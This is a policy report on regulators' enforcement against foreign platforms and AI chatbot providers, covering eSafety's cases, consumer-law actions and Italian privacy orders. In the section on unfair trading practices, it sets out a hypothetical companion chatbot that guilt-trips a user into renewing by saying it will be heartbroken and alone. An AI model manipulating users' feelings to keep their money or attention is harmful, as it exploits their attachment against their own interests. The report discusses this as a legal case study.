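If the fine can't be collected, the small app's main risk is losing its Australian customers. Since complying costs A$300,000 and the market is worth A$400,000, it would comply only if it thought the chance of being cut off was at least 75%. If it had already built age checks for Britain and could extend them to Australia for A$50,000, a chance of about 13% would be enough.

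## What has Australia's online safety regulator achieved against foreign platforms?

eSafety has won one court penalty against a foreign platform: A$650,000 from X Corp in May 2026, more than three years after its first notice. Companies have changed their services far more often than they have paid. Some added age checks or changed their settings, and a few left Australia. It is harder to tell how many did so because of eSafety, since most were also facing lawsuits or new laws elsewhere.

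The table lists the main actions since 2023. The entries under the industry codes and standards come from eSafety's *Enforcement actions and outcomes*, which omits several names for public safety reasons.

| Start | Service | Provider's country | Step taken | Time elapsed | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2023 | X (then Twitter) | United States | Transparency notice, infringement notice, court case | 3 years 3 months | Breach admitted; A$650,000 penalty |
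| Feb 2023 | Google | United States | Transparency notice, formal warning | 8 months | Warning on record |
| Mar 2024 | Telegram | United Arab Emirates | Transparency notice, infringement notice | Over a year | Telegram sued, then dropped its case |
| Apr 2024 | X | United States | Removal notice, court case | 7 weeks | eSafety dropped the case |
| Aug 2025 | OmeTV (video chat with strangers) | Portugal | Formal warning | Not published | Breach on record |
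| Sept 2025 | Three nudify services | Not listed | Formal warning | Under 4 months | Left Australia; returned with age checks |
| Oct 2025 | Character.AI, Nomi, Chai, Chub AI | Mainly United States | Transparency notices | 5 months to publication | Three changed their services; one left |
| Dec 2025 | Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube | United States; China (TikTok) | Investigations under the under-16 rule | Nearly 12 months | No penalty; court case announced |
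| May 2026 | Nudify service | Argentina | Direction to comply | 10 weeks from start of code | No penalty reported |
| June 2026 | Unnamed service | Not listed | Direction to comply | 14 weeks from start of code | No penalty reported |
| July 2026 | Telegram | United Arab Emirates | Court case | 4 months, after a year's investigation | Before the court |
| Aug 2026 | Roblox | United States | Enforceable undertaking | Not published | Promised safeguards for children |
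| Nov 2026 | Unnamed service | Not listed | Breach listed | 8 months from start of code | No penalty reported |

A company that made a change after eSafety acted may have done so for other reasons. The evidence that eSafety caused the change is stronger if the company made it only in Australia, or if it fixed something eSafety had specifically complained about.

### X Corp's three-year argument

In February 2023 eSafety sent transparency notices to Google, Twitter, Twitch, TikTok and Discord, according to The Conversation's *Australia has fined X Australia over child sex abuse material concerns*. Twitter had five weeks to answer 31 questions about child sexual abuse material. Three weeks after the notice, Twitter, a Delaware company, merged into X Corp, a Nevada company.

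X Corp sent a report on the due date, but it left some questions blank and answered others only in part. eSafety listed the gaps on 6 April, and X Corp replied on 5 May, by which time the breach had lasted 37 days.

That October, eSafety gave Google a formal warning for generic answers and sent X Corp an infringement notice for A$610,500 (A$16,500 a day for 37 days). X Corp went to court instead of paying. According to eSafety's *Statement* on the hearing, X Corp argued that a notice given to Twitter could not be enforced against a different company. eSafety sued for a civil penalty in December 2023.

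X Corp lost in court in October 2024 and again on appeal in July 2025. Under American merger law, the company that survives a merger takes over the liabilities of the one that disappears, and the Australian courts held that these included the duty to answer eSafety. eSafety's *Full Federal Court rejects X Corp. appeal* stresses that if X Corp had won, a foreign provider could have escaped an Australian notice by reorganizing itself at home.

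X Corp then admitted the breach and agreed a penalty with eSafety. Justice Wheelahan of the Federal Court of Australia approved it in *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp (Civil Penalty)* (2026), and gave X Corp 45 days to pay A$650,000 plus A$100,000 towards eSafety's costs. The penalty was only A$39,500 more than the infringement notice X Corp had refused to pay in 2023. With the costs order, three years of litigation added A$139,500 to what X Corp owed, not counting its own legal fees.

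The penalty was small partly because both sides accepted a maximum of A$687,500 for the whole breach. Applying that maximum to each of the 37 days would have allowed a penalty of about A$25 million. The judge also accepted that the breach was short, that this was Twitter's first notice of the kind and that the answers took a lot of work. He wanted a sum that was "not simply a cost of doing business", but A$750,000 seems unlikely to trouble a company of X's size.

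eSafety (2025), a release under freedom of information law, puts the regulator's outside legal fees at A$2.19 million from January 2023 to 1 September 2025. That covers every case, not only X Corp's, but it leaves out the final stage of this one. The penalty itself goes to the government. A regulator could not afford many cases like this if it expected penalties to cover the cost.

The rulings matter more than the money. A provider can no longer expect a merger to end its duty to answer eSafety. In a separate dispute over a March 2024 notice to X, a tribunal confirmed that eSafety may ask specific questions as long as they relate to the government's safety expectations. In her May 2026 *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*, eSafety commissioner Julie Inman Grant called the case one of the few that any regulator in the world has won against X.

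### Companion chatbots

eSafety sent its notices to Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI on 16 October 2025 and published the findings in March 2026. The questions covered July to September 2025. None of the four had a robust age check at the time, because they relied on app store ratings or on users stating their own age. Only Character.AI directed users to help when it detected messages about self-harm. Neither Chai nor Nomi told eSafety that it reported child sexual abuse material to any authority, and Nomi's response to a user who repeatedly tried to generate such material was a seven-day suspension.

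A test account could not have revealed most of this. The companies also had to state how many user reports they had confirmed worldwide. In three months, Character.AI confirmed 3,164 about pornography, 1,527 about child sexual abuse material and 642 about self-harm. Nomi confirmed none about pornography and two in each of the other categories. Character.AI has far more users, but Nomi's numbers may also be low because its users didn't know how to report a problem or didn't bother.

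All four companies changed something, as eSafety announced when it published the findings.

| Service | Change | Other likely reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Age checks for Australian users; no chat for under-18s; software that judges the mood of a conversation | American lawsuits; Australia's new codes |
| Chai | No free chat; live redirection of some harmful prompts; better reporting tools | The new codes |
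| Nomi | Better detection of child abuse and self-harm material; a promise of further age checks | The new codes |
| Chub AI | Blocked Australian users | The approach of the new codes |

Australia probably had little influence on Character.AI's biggest change, ending open-ended chat for under-18s in every country. The company announced this on 29 October 2025, thirteen days after the notice, which is very little time to redesign a product. Families in the United States had also been suing the company for a year by then. Australia more likely influenced the company's Australian age checks, which arrived in early 2026, around the time the codes made them compulsory for chatbots that can generate pornography, so the codes probably had more to do with them than the notice did.

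The evidence on the other three companies is thinner. eSafety says Chub AI blocked Australia following the notice process, but the new codes were also about to take effect. Nomi promised to add "further age assurance functionality" but gave no date. Chai decided to charge for chat, which puts off some teenagers, but a payment card is a crude age check and many can borrow one. The notices probably sped up some of these changes and certainly put the companies' weaknesses on record. No published evidence shows that a notice alone made any of the four do something it would otherwise have refused to do.

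eSafety's four notices to companion apps also do not cover most of children's use of AI for companionship. In its survey of children, 54% of those who had used any AI assistant or companion had used one for what the regulator calls companion-type purposes. For example, 33% had asked for advice about what to do in a situation, and 22% had talked about their feelings or problems. The 54% represents more than a million children nationally, about five times the number who have ever used a companion app, so most of them must have been talking to general assistants.

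Much of eSafety's influence on companies comes from letters and meetings with no legal force. These are quick and inexpensive, but a recent case shows that they can end up in court. eSafety had asked X to consider whether a post by a user, Ms Baumgarten, broke X's terms of service. She challenged the request, and a tribunal decided that it had the power to review what eSafety had done. eSafety appealed. According to eSafety, the Full Federal Court held that the facts the tribunal had found allowed that conclusion. One of the judges was inclined to think that the commissioner can make requests that carry no immediate legal consequences. eSafety would be wise to state clearly when a letter is only a request.

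### Nudify services

eSafety's clearest success against an AI service concerns three nudify services that people had used to make child sexual exploitation material in Australian schools. Its list of breaches includes an unnamed provider that on 2 September 2025 was doing too little to disrupt and deter such material, which appears to be the same case. By the end of the year all three services had withdrawn from Australia. Since they pulled out of this one country soon after eSafety acted, eSafety is the likeliest cause.

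The services added age checks when they relaunched under a new owner. This is a real gain for children, but adults can presumably still use the services to make fake nudes of people without their consent. The codes could not have prevented this, because they regulate who may use such a service and what it does about illegal material but do not ban the service itself.

The next case, against the Argentina-based service that ignored eSafety's letters, has produced less. eSafety emailed its direction on 19 May because, according to the *Notice Directing Compliance with Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code*, the service let people generate or view pornography without an age check. The company had 30 days to ask eSafety to reconsider. A week after the direction, the commissioner told senators that around 50,000 Australians a month were using the site.

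eSafety listed a second direction on 16 June for breaches of the same two clauses. It probably concerns a different service, since the next step against the first would have been a court case or an order to search engines. Neither company appeared in eSafety's list of court cases when it last updated that list, on 29 July. If the Argentine provider has still not replied, a civil penalty would be easy to win and nearly impossible to collect.

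The entry of 6 November 2026 concerns a service under the code for messaging, chat and online gaming. eSafety does not say whether the service uses AI. The provider had not assessed its risks and did not give eSafety its risk profile when asked. eSafety can establish breaches like these from abroad without arguing about what was reasonable, because it only has to check whether the provider produced the document.

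### Roblox and Telegram

Roblox, an American gaming platform popular with children, gave eSafety an enforceable undertaking on 19 August 2026. It promised to take steps to keep adults from contacting under-16s without a parent's consent, make under-16s' accounts private by default, and give users easy ways to report illegal material. An undertaking is easier for a company to sign because it is not a finding that the company broke the law. Roblox was facing child safety lawsuits in the United States, so eSafety was probably not its only reason for signing. But Australia can enforce the promises in court, whatever happens in the American cases.

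Telegram has resisted for longer. In February 2025 eSafety sent it an infringement notice for A$957,780 for answering a transparency notice months late. In April Telegram went to court, arguing that it was not the "provider" of its own app and that eSafety had not properly given it the notice. eSafety reported that Telegram later dropped the case.

On 29 July 2026 eSafety sued Telegram over terrorist material, its first court case under the industry codes and standards. eSafety alleges that videos of executions stayed up for as long as three weeks after Australians reported them, and that Telegram took nearly three months to remove known footage of the Christchurch and Buffalo shootings. The maximum penalty is A$54.6 million. eSafety lists the provider as "Telegram FZ-LLC or Telegram Messenger, Inc.", and the case names a second respondent besides Telegram FZ-LLC. Together, these should make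 it harder for Telegram to argue again that eSafety has the wrong company.

Two weeks later, in August 2026, eSafety lost a case to X Corp that could help Telegram. The Telegram case and the Roblox undertaking both depend on the standard for "relevant electronic services", which covers messaging, chat and online games. eSafety had written the standard to override the social media code wherever a service fitted both, in order to stop companies from "forum shopping" between the two, according to an internal email. X Corp objected, and Justice Raper of the Federal Court of Australia held that a service can belong to only one category. X is a social media service, so the standard does not apply to it.

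The ruling is unlikely to affect Roblox, because the statutory definition expressly covers games. Telegram is a messaging app, but it also has public channels with unlimited audiences. If Telegram persuades the court that it is really a social media service, eSafety could lose without the judge deciding whether Telegram left the videos up too long.

If eSafety wins its court case against Telegram, it will still have to collect any penalty from a company based in Dubai. The University of Sydney's *Australia's online watchdog is taking messaging app Telegram to court* raises the possibility of a ban if Telegram refuses to pay. Whether Australia would ban an app that it says gets 1.5 million Australian visits a month is both a political and a legal question.

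### The under-16 account rule

Since 10 December 2025, social media platforms have had to take reasonable steps to stop Australians under 16 from having accounts. This is the largest test so far of whether foreign companies will obey an Australian safety duty, because it applies to all the biggest platforms at once and requires them to give up users. The rule does not cover stand-alone chatbots.

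By mid-December, the platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, according to figures eSafety legally required them to supply. By early March, they had stopped more than 300,000 other accounts from signing in. AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026) reported a government total of more than five million in June.

These figures count accounts rather than children. Australia has only about 2.5 million children aged 10 to 17, and many have accounts on several platforms, including some they no longer use. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026) warns against using the figures to judge whether a platform complied. They do show that foreign companies acted on a large scale before eSafety had penalized anyone. The law almost certainly caused this change, which was specific to Australia and came when the law took effect.

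For two weeks from 19 January 2026, eSafety ran a survey of parents and carers whose children were between 8 and 15. Of the 898 who took part, 49.7% said their child had an account on at least one platform before the rule, and 31.3% said their child had one afterwards. Among parents whose child had been on Instagram, Snapchat or TikTok, about seven in ten said the child still had the account, compared with just under half for YouTube. The most common reason, chosen by 66.8% of parents whose children still had accounts, was that the platform had not yet asked the child to prove their age.

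eSafety is also following more than 4,000 children and families over two years. In that study, account ownership among children aged 10 to 15 fell from about 52.4% to 42.1% in the first three months, according to eSafety. That is a fall of about 20%, against 37% in the parents' survey. The age groups and dates differ, but part of the gap may come from who answered. The larger study also showed that parents had become less aware of their children's social media use, especially for girls and for children aged 10 to 12. If children moved to accounts their parents didn't know about, a survey of parents would overstate the fall.

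In May the commissioner told senators that the number of under-16s with accounts had fallen by 37%, which matches the parents' survey. The 20% fall that eSafety published two months later is probably closer to the truth, but that is still a substantial fall in three months. The surveys measure accounts, not how much time children spend on social media or whether their lives have improved.

#### Why eSafety has not fined anyone

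eSafety raised concerns about Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube in *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues*, published on 31 March 2026. Some platforms had invited children who had already given an age under 16 to try an age check anyway. Some let a child repeat the same check until it put their age at 16 or over. Others made it difficult for parents to report an underage account. eSafety aimed to decide on enforcement by mid-2026.

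By late May eSafety had not fined anyone. "Unfortunately, we do not have a fine-issuing button," the commissioner told senators. eSafety can issue infringement notices, but if a company refuses to pay, as X Corp did, eSafety has to prove its case in court. It must show that a platform lacked appropriate systems, not just that many children still have accounts. The court would judge what was reasonable for that platform given the technology available.

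Pressure without fines had some effect. The commissioner said that the platform that had let children attempt a face scan many times a day no longer did, and that others had begun checking accounts whose owners had raised their stated age to 16 around the time the rule began, or had made it easier for parents to report a child. These changes fix faults that eSafety had raised with the companies, so they are the best evidence that the regulator, and not just the law, changed what platforms did. But eSafety is the only source for them and did not name the platforms.

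eSafety's claim to have influenced the app stores is weaker. In June and July, Apple and Google announced tools in Australia that let parents share a child's age range with apps. eSafety calls this a benefit of the under-16 rule, and says Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, told the prime minister in a call that the rule had inspired Apple's tool. The call suggests some influence, and Australia was a pilot market for both companies. But both were already building such tools because of app store laws in American states such as Texas and Utah.

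#### The stronger law and the promised court case

In late June the government announced a bill to double the maximum penalty and widen eSafety's powers to gather evidence. The bill would let the commissioner demand documents from platforms and from third parties such as app stores and age-check companies, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Stronger powers and double the penalties for world-leading social media law*. For example, a company that provides face scans for age checks may know how many attempts a platform allowed each user.

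The House of Representatives passed the bill on 1 July (Digital Policy Alert, *Australia*), but the Senate sent it to an eight-week inquiry (Maguire, 2026, *Australian bill strengthening under-16 social media ban delayed for inquiry*). The committee backed the bill in August (So, 2026, *Senate committee backs bill boosting eSafety commissioner authority*). It returned to Parliament in the second week of September.

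The bill is now law. The communications minister, Anika Wells, told Bloomberg on 19 October that its powers were already in force. 凤凰网's *违反未成年社交媒体禁令，澳大利亚将起诉脸书等五大平台* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, reports that the government had raised the maximum penalty to A$109.2 million and that eSafety could now summon current and former employees for questioning. Earlier reports gave the new maximum as A$99 million, which uses the older value of a penalty unit.

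The new evidence powers probably matter more than the higher penalties. Angus and Parker point out in *Australia's social media ban has an enforcement problem* that these powers only bring the under-16 rule into line with eSafety's other duties. For at least nine months, Parliament had therefore left the regulator with weaker tools for its most prominent rule than for the rest of its work. EconoTimes' *The government is 'doubling down' on its social media ban* (2026) also argued that bigger penalties would not be enough. The higher maximum will probably not apply to breaches from before the change, since courts normally apply the limit in force at the time of the breach.

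Wells also said she expected court action against all five platforms. *Social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Australia prepares to sue social platforms over age violations* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported this as a plan to sue Meta (which owns Facebook and Instagram), TikTok, Snap and YouTube. But Wells said only that the commissioner was using her new powers to prepare a case. By early December there was no public sign that eSafety had filed one. Its online list of court cases did not include one in mid-November, but eSafety had not updated the list since July.

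On 22 October, de Guzman (2026) reported in *Meta Sued in Australia Over Alleged Harm to Children* that a private class action had been brought against Meta, ahead of eSafety's planned case. The class action is separate from that case, and the people bringing it do not have to wait for the regulator.

If eSafety files in early 2027 and the case takes as long as X Corp's did from filing to penalty, judgment would come in mid-2029, when children who were 13 at the start of the rule will be old enough to have accounts.

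## How far does consumer protection law reach AI services?

Australia's consumer regulator, the ACCC, won an A$60 million penalty against Google in 2022, about 92 times the penalty eSafety won against X Corp. Consumer law reaches an AI service when its provider tells customers something untrue. It has much less effect when a chatbot harms people but its provider has made no promises.

Consumer protection law suits a smaller country because it is already in force and covers any company that sells to local customers, as the Valve case showed. It needs no definition of AI, so the regulator doesn't have to decide which category of online service a chatbot belongs to. The regulator can check whether a provider's own statements about safety, age limits or accuracy are true. The Australian Treasury's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2025) found the existing protections generally well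 adapted to AI. Some respondents worried that the law punishes honest mistakes, since chatbots sometimes make up false answers (hallucinations). The review found no reason for an exception and left businesses responsible for ensuring that their technology is fit for its purpose.

### What the law bans in Australia and Canada

Section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law bans misleading or deceptive conduct in business. It carries no fine, so regulators seeking fines rely on narrower bans, such as section 29 on false claims about the quality or benefits of goods and services. A company can break these rules even while acting honestly and carefully. Since 28 March 2026, the maximum penalty for a company has been the greatest of A$100 million, three times the benefit it gained or, if a court cannot work out the benefit, 30% of its adjusted turnover during the breach, according to the Parliamentary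 Library's *Competition and Consumer Amendment (Unfair Trading Practices) Bill 2026* (2026).

The ACCC and the state consumer agencies enforce the law together. Anyone can ask a court for an injunction, and people who lose money can claim damages, but suing alone is risky. *Federal Court denies Australian Consumer Law claims against Microsoft* (Carolino, 2026) describes a man who sued over three statements in emails he had exchanged with Microsoft staff. He served the company by posting the papers to an American address. The judge found he had no reasonable prospect of proving the emails misleading, dismissed the case and ordered him to pay Microsoft's costs.

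Canada's Competition Act bans claims to the public that are false or misleading in a material respect, meaning one that could affect a buyer's decision. It also bans claims about a product's performance that the company has not properly tested, and the company must prove it did the testing. The regulator does not have to show that the claim deceived anyone or that anyone who saw it was in Canada.

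In Canada, the maximum penalty for a company is C$10 million (C$15 million for repeat cases) or three times the benefit it gained, whichever is higher. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Competition Act expanded private enforcement rights now in force* explains that if nobody can reasonably calculate the benefit, 3% of the company's worldwide revenue replaces the tripled amount. A company that took due care can avoid the penalty. Knowingly or recklessly misleading the public is also a crime.

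The head of the Competition Bureau, Canada's competition and consumer regulator, usually brings deceptive marketing cases. Private parties have also been able to bring them since 20 June 2025 (Competition Bureau, 2025), but they need permission from the Competition Tribunal, a specialist court. The Tribunal can grant permission if it finds the case would serve the public interest (Mondaq, *Canada expands private litigation regime under Competition Act*). A consumer group could therefore bring a case against a chatbot company that the Bureau did not have time to pursue.

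Courts and tribunals have also held companies responsible for what their software tells customers. Trivago, a hotel comparison site based in Germany, advertised that it would help Australians find the cheapest rates, but its algorithm favored hotel sites that paid it more. In about two-thirds of listings, the top offer was not the cheapest. In Canada, a British Columbia tribunal ordered Air Canada in 2024 to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, though this was a small claim for negligence rather than a consumer law case. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. If a companion chatbot tells a paying user that it is human or a licensed therapist, a regulator could argue that the provider has made a false claim.

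### The record against foreign technology companies

The table lists the main cases. Only the last two concern AI assistants or chatbots.

| Case | Conduct | Period of conduct | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition Bureau and Facebook | Said users could control who saw their information, but let some app developers see it | Aug 2012 – June 2018 | C$9 million and C$500,000 in costs (May 2020) | Settled without a trial |
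| ACCC v Trivago | Claimed to show the cheapest hotel rates | From Dec 2016 | A$44.7 million (Apr 2022) | 3 years 8 months from lawsuit |
| ACCC v Google | Told Android users that one setting controlled whether it kept their location data, when a second setting also did | Jan 2017 – Dec 2018 | A$60 million (Aug 2022) | 2 years 10 months from lawsuit |
| ACCC v Meta companies | Promoted Onavo Protect, a free VPN app, as protecting users' data while Meta used the data commercially | Feb 2016 – Oct 2017 | A$20 million (July 2023) | 2 years 7 months from lawsuit |
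| ACCC v Microsoft | Allegedly hid a cheaper plan when it added its AI assistant, Copilot | From Oct 2024 | Before the court | Sued Oct 2025 |
| Italian competition authority and DeepSeek | Allegedly gave no clear warning about false answers | Case opened June 2025 | Binding commitments, no fine | About 7 months |

Google's location settings, Onavo Protect, Facebook and Trivago were all free to use, so a free chatbot is not automatically exempt from the rules on misleading claims. Two foreign Meta subsidiaries, Onavo Inc and Facebook Israel, paid penalties of A$10 million each, but both belonged to a group with a large Australian business to protect.

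The fines were small for companies of this size. The ACCC estimated that Google's conduct affected 1.3 million Australian accounts, so the penalty was about A$46 per account. Facebook's C$9 million penalty in Canada was close to the maximum at the time, C$10 million for a first case. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay the US Federal Trade Commission US$5 billion over related privacy practices, partly because it had broken an earlier American order. Canada changed its formula in 2022. If the new 3% limit had applied to Facebook's 2019 revenue, the maximum would have been about US$2.1 billion.

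#### Microsoft and the hidden plan

In October 2024 Microsoft added Copilot to its Microsoft 365 Personal and Family subscriptions in Australia and raised the annual price of the Personal plan from A$109 to A$159 and the Family plan from A$139 to A$179. According to the ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, two emails and a blog post led existing subscribers to believe they had to pay more or cancel. They could keep their old plan at the old price, without Copilot, but saw that offer only after they had started to cancel. The ACCC says this misled about 2.7 million people.

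The ACCC learned of the "Classic" plans largely from customer complaints and discussions on Reddit. That evidence was available in Australia, whereas eSafety had to ask the companion chatbot companies how their safety systems worked.

Ten days after the lawsuit began, Microsoft apologized to subscribers and offered refunds to those who switched to the cheaper plan. It is still fighting the case, and by July 2026 it had filed its defence but the court had not given judgment. *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices* (2026), an analysis by the Australian law firm Maddocks, describes Microsoft's main arguments. Microsoft admits that the emails did not mention the Classic plans, but says those plans were a temporary offer for customers who were about to leave. It also argues that subscribers expect software to change, and that its Australian subsidiary only resold a product whose emails the American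 parent had written. Maddocks expects Microsoft to have difficulty with these arguments, because a message that sets out a customer's choices can mislead by leaving one out.

If all 2.7 million subscribers had paid the extra A$40 to A$50 for a year, Microsoft would have gained A$108 million to A$135 million. Three times that is A$324 million to A$405 million, far above the fixed maximum penalty of A$50 million that applied at the time. The real benefit was smaller, since some customers wanted Copilot or would have accepted the increase anyway.

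Regulators in other countries have responded differently to the same conduct. Britain's competition regulator was investigating it by July 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*). New Zealand's Commerce Commission decided not to act on a complaint, according to *Microsoft 365 price hike was misleading, alleges Australian regulator* (Gelling, 2025).

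### Italy's chatbot cases

Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, has brought consumer protection cases directly against chatbot providers. In June 2025 it opened an investigation into the Chinese company DeepSeek for allegedly failing to warn users clearly that its chatbot may produce false information. Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek* (5 January 2026) reports that the AGCM closed the case after DeepSeek agreed to binding commitments.

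Two similar cases involved Mistral, a French company, and the Turkish provider of Nova AI, an app that gives access to several other companies' chatbots. The AGCM announced the results of all three investigations on 30 April 2026 and did not find that any of the companies had broken the law. The AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026) describes permanent warnings in Italian below the chat window and clearer information before people sign up. DeepSeek also promised to invest in reducing hallucinations, while acknowledging that nobody can yet prevent them entirely. It agreed to translate its English-only terms into Italian (GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence*).

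These cases took months rather than years and produced changes by companies in China and Turkey. The companies probably agreed because adding a warning below a chat window costs almost nothing. The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI* reports that they had 120 days to comply before they could face fines. A warning may help someone who uses a chatbot to look up a medicine or a tax rule. It would do little for a teenager who has become attached to a companion chatbot and already knows it is a chatbot.

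### A companion app advertised as safe for teenagers

Suppose an American company tests a companion app before launch by having staff pose as 14-year-olds in 1,000 conversations, and the chatbot takes part in sexual role-play in 60 of them. The company then advertises the app as "safe for teens" and sells it to 20,000 Australian subscribers for A$15 a month.

The ACCC would have to prove that the company made the claim to Australians in the course of business, and that the claim was untrue as an ordinary parent would understand it. It would not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that any child was harmed. The dispute would be over the meaning of "safe". The company would say that no parent expects a chatbot to behave perfectly, and the ACCC would reply that few parents expect sexual role-play in one out of 17 conversations.

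The company's test results would be strong evidence in the case and would support a higher penalty, since courts punish deliberate conduct more severely. The ACCC can legally demand documents, but a company with nobody in Australia might not reply. The ACCC could then repeat the tests with its own accounts, or look for the results in the filings of an American lawsuit.

Canada's rule on untested claims could avoid this problem. If the Tribunal accepted that "safe for teens" is a claim about performance, the company would have to show that it had done adequate tests before using the slogan. It would lose on that point whether it kept its results secret or produced these results.

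An Australian court could order the company to:

- stop using the slogan and publish corrections;
- refund subscribers, at a cost of up to A$3.6 million for one year;
- set up a program to prevent further breaches;
- pay a penalty of up to A$100 million, since three times a year's revenue is only A$10.8 million.

An actual penalty would be far below that maximum, and the refunds would probably be easier to collect abroad.

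The court would be less likely to order the company to fix the chatbot. The company could comply by deleting three words from its advertisements and could then keep selling the same app to teenagers.

### Providers that promise nothing

A regulator has much weaker grounds for a case against a company that never calls its app safe. The company can still mislead people by staying silent if customers would reasonably expect it to disclose something it knows. A parent might expect to be told that a chatbot often turns sexual with children, but the regulator would have to prove that the expectation was reasonable and that the company knew about the problem. The Australian Treasury accepts that such cases can be difficult for consumers to prove but considers the burden appropriate.

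However, few companies are completely silent. The claims about Onavo Protect appeared in its app store listings. Developers also help determine an app's age rating by answering the store's questions about its content. If a developer answers falsely and the store displays a rating of 12 or over, the ACCC could argue that the developer misled parents. But it would have to show that parents saw the rating as the developer's claim rather than the store's.

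Other parts of the consumer law apply even when a company does not advertise. A court can strike out an unfair term in a standard contract, such as one that excludes all responsibility for harm, and penalize the company for using it. Companies must also provide services with due care and skill, and goods must be safe and of acceptable quality. These guarantees fit free apps less well, because the statute's definition of supplying goods covers sale, exchange, lease and hire. Free users also have no payment to be refunded, and Canada caps refunds at what customers paid.

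Australian law makes manufacturers liable for safety defects in goods and lets the government recall goods that may injure people, so it matters for safety whether a chatbot counts as goods or a service. Computer software counts as goods, so a downloaded app might qualify, but a chatbot that runs on a company's servers and opens in a browser looks more like a service. The Australian Treasury's review also notes that no court has applied the rules on safety defects to psychological harm and no government has recalled a product over it, though the Treasury thought such a recall might be possible in the most serious cases.

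Australian law also bars people from recovering damages for death or personal injury under the rules on misleading claims, except in tobacco cases. Personal injury includes recognized psychiatric illness. If a child became seriously depressed after using the app in the example, the parents might get the subscription fees back but would have to claim for the illness some other way, such as through the new right to sue under the duty of care.

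### Australia's ban on unfair trading practices

Australia has already legislated to cover some conduct that misleads nobody. Parliament passed a ban on unfair trading practices on 2 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to the Australian Treasury's *Unfair trading tricks and traps to be banned* (2026). The new section 28B applies to conduct connected with supplying goods or services to a consumer. A regulator will have to prove two things:

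- the company manipulated the consumer, or unreasonably distorted the environment in which the consumer makes a decision;
- this caused, or was likely to cause, financial or other detriment to the consumer.

The government's explanatory memorandum describes manipulation as wrongful interference that changes what people do, against their own interests. Manipulation can include exploiting common psychological biases and doesn't require dishonesty. Detriment can include wasted time and frustration. The Parliamentary Library notes that courts have already taken distress into account in cases of unconscionable conduct, a more extreme kind of unfairness that the consumer law bans. The maximum penalties are the same as for false claims.

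Suppose a user tries to cancel a subscription to a companion chatbot, the chatbot says it will be heartbroken and alone, and the user pays for another six months. That is a strong case under section 28B, because the chatbot manipulated the user's feelings and cost the user money. The new subscription rules, which require a straightforward way to cancel, might also apply. If the same chatbot pleads with a user of the free version not to log off, the regulator would have to rely on the user's lost time or distress. The company would answer that every game and television series tries to keep its audience. A court would then have to decide when holding someone's attention becomes exploiting an attachment, with little precedent to guide it.

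Business and consumer groups both criticized the ban during drafting. The Australian Industry Group, which represents employers, warned that counting wasted time as harm would leave companies unsure which marketing practices were lawful. A committee of the Law Council of Australia doubted that the existing law had a gap. Consumer groups complained that the draft focused on the sales process rather than what happens after a purchase. That is the more serious problem for companion apps, because users usually become attached after signing up. The words "manipulates the consumer" are broad enough to cover later conduct, but judges could read them narrowly.

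For adults, section 28B may matter more than the duty of care, because it protects any consumer, while the duty's rule on emotional dependence protects only children. Section 28B may also be more likely to survive a change of government. Angus Taylor has promised to repeal the duty of care, but in 2022 he urged the government to act on an ACCC report that recommended tougher laws for digital platforms.

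## What have privacy regulators achieved against AI companies?

Privacy regulators were the first authorities to act against chatbots, and they have changed how several companies handle personal data. They have worked fastest where they could stop a service, as in Italy, and slowest where they could only recommend changes, as in Canada. Fines have achieved little so far. In March 2026, an Italian court annulled the largest fine against a chatbot company.

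Privacy regulators were the first to act against AI companies because their laws already covered chatbots. A company processes personal data when it trains a model on web pages about real people, stores what users tell the chatbot, or lets the model write about a named person. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis, such as consent or a contract, for each use of personal data. It has applied since 2018, including to foreign companies that have no office in the EU but serve people there. In early 2023, Britain had not yet passed its Online Safety Act, and Australia's age-check rules for chatbots were three years away.

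The GDPR also lets a national regulator ban data processing immediately, before it has finished investigating. A chatbot can't reply without processing what the user typed, so a ban on processing Italians' data in practice stops the company from serving them.

### Italy's stop orders

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the San Francisco company Luka to suspend its companion chatbot, Replika. The Garante acted because of risks to children, according to Insurance Journal's *Italy's Data Watchdog Fines AI Company Replika's Developer $5.6 Million* (2025). Luka marketed Replika as good for users' emotional wellbeing and asked only for a name, an email address and a gender at sign-up. Children can't make a binding contract under Italian law, so the Garante reasoned that Luka could not use a contract as its legal basis for processing their data.

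The Garante fined Luka €5 million two years and three months later, in May 2025. According to the EDPB's *AI*, a notice from the board that brings together the EU's privacy regulators, Luka had no valid legal basis for processing personal data, gave users poor information, collected more data than it needed and had not designed the service to protect data. The Garante also ordered Luka to comply and said the age check it had since added was still deficient. The Garante's *AI* (2025), which announced the fine, mentions Luka's pending court appeal and a new investigation into how the company trained its model.

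The case against ChatGPT began with a data breach on 20 March 2023, when some users could see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked Italian users. The Garante then listed the changes it wanted, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April. OpenAI had added a clearer privacy notice and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training. It had also begun asking Italian users to confirm that they were old enough, but it did not verify their answers.

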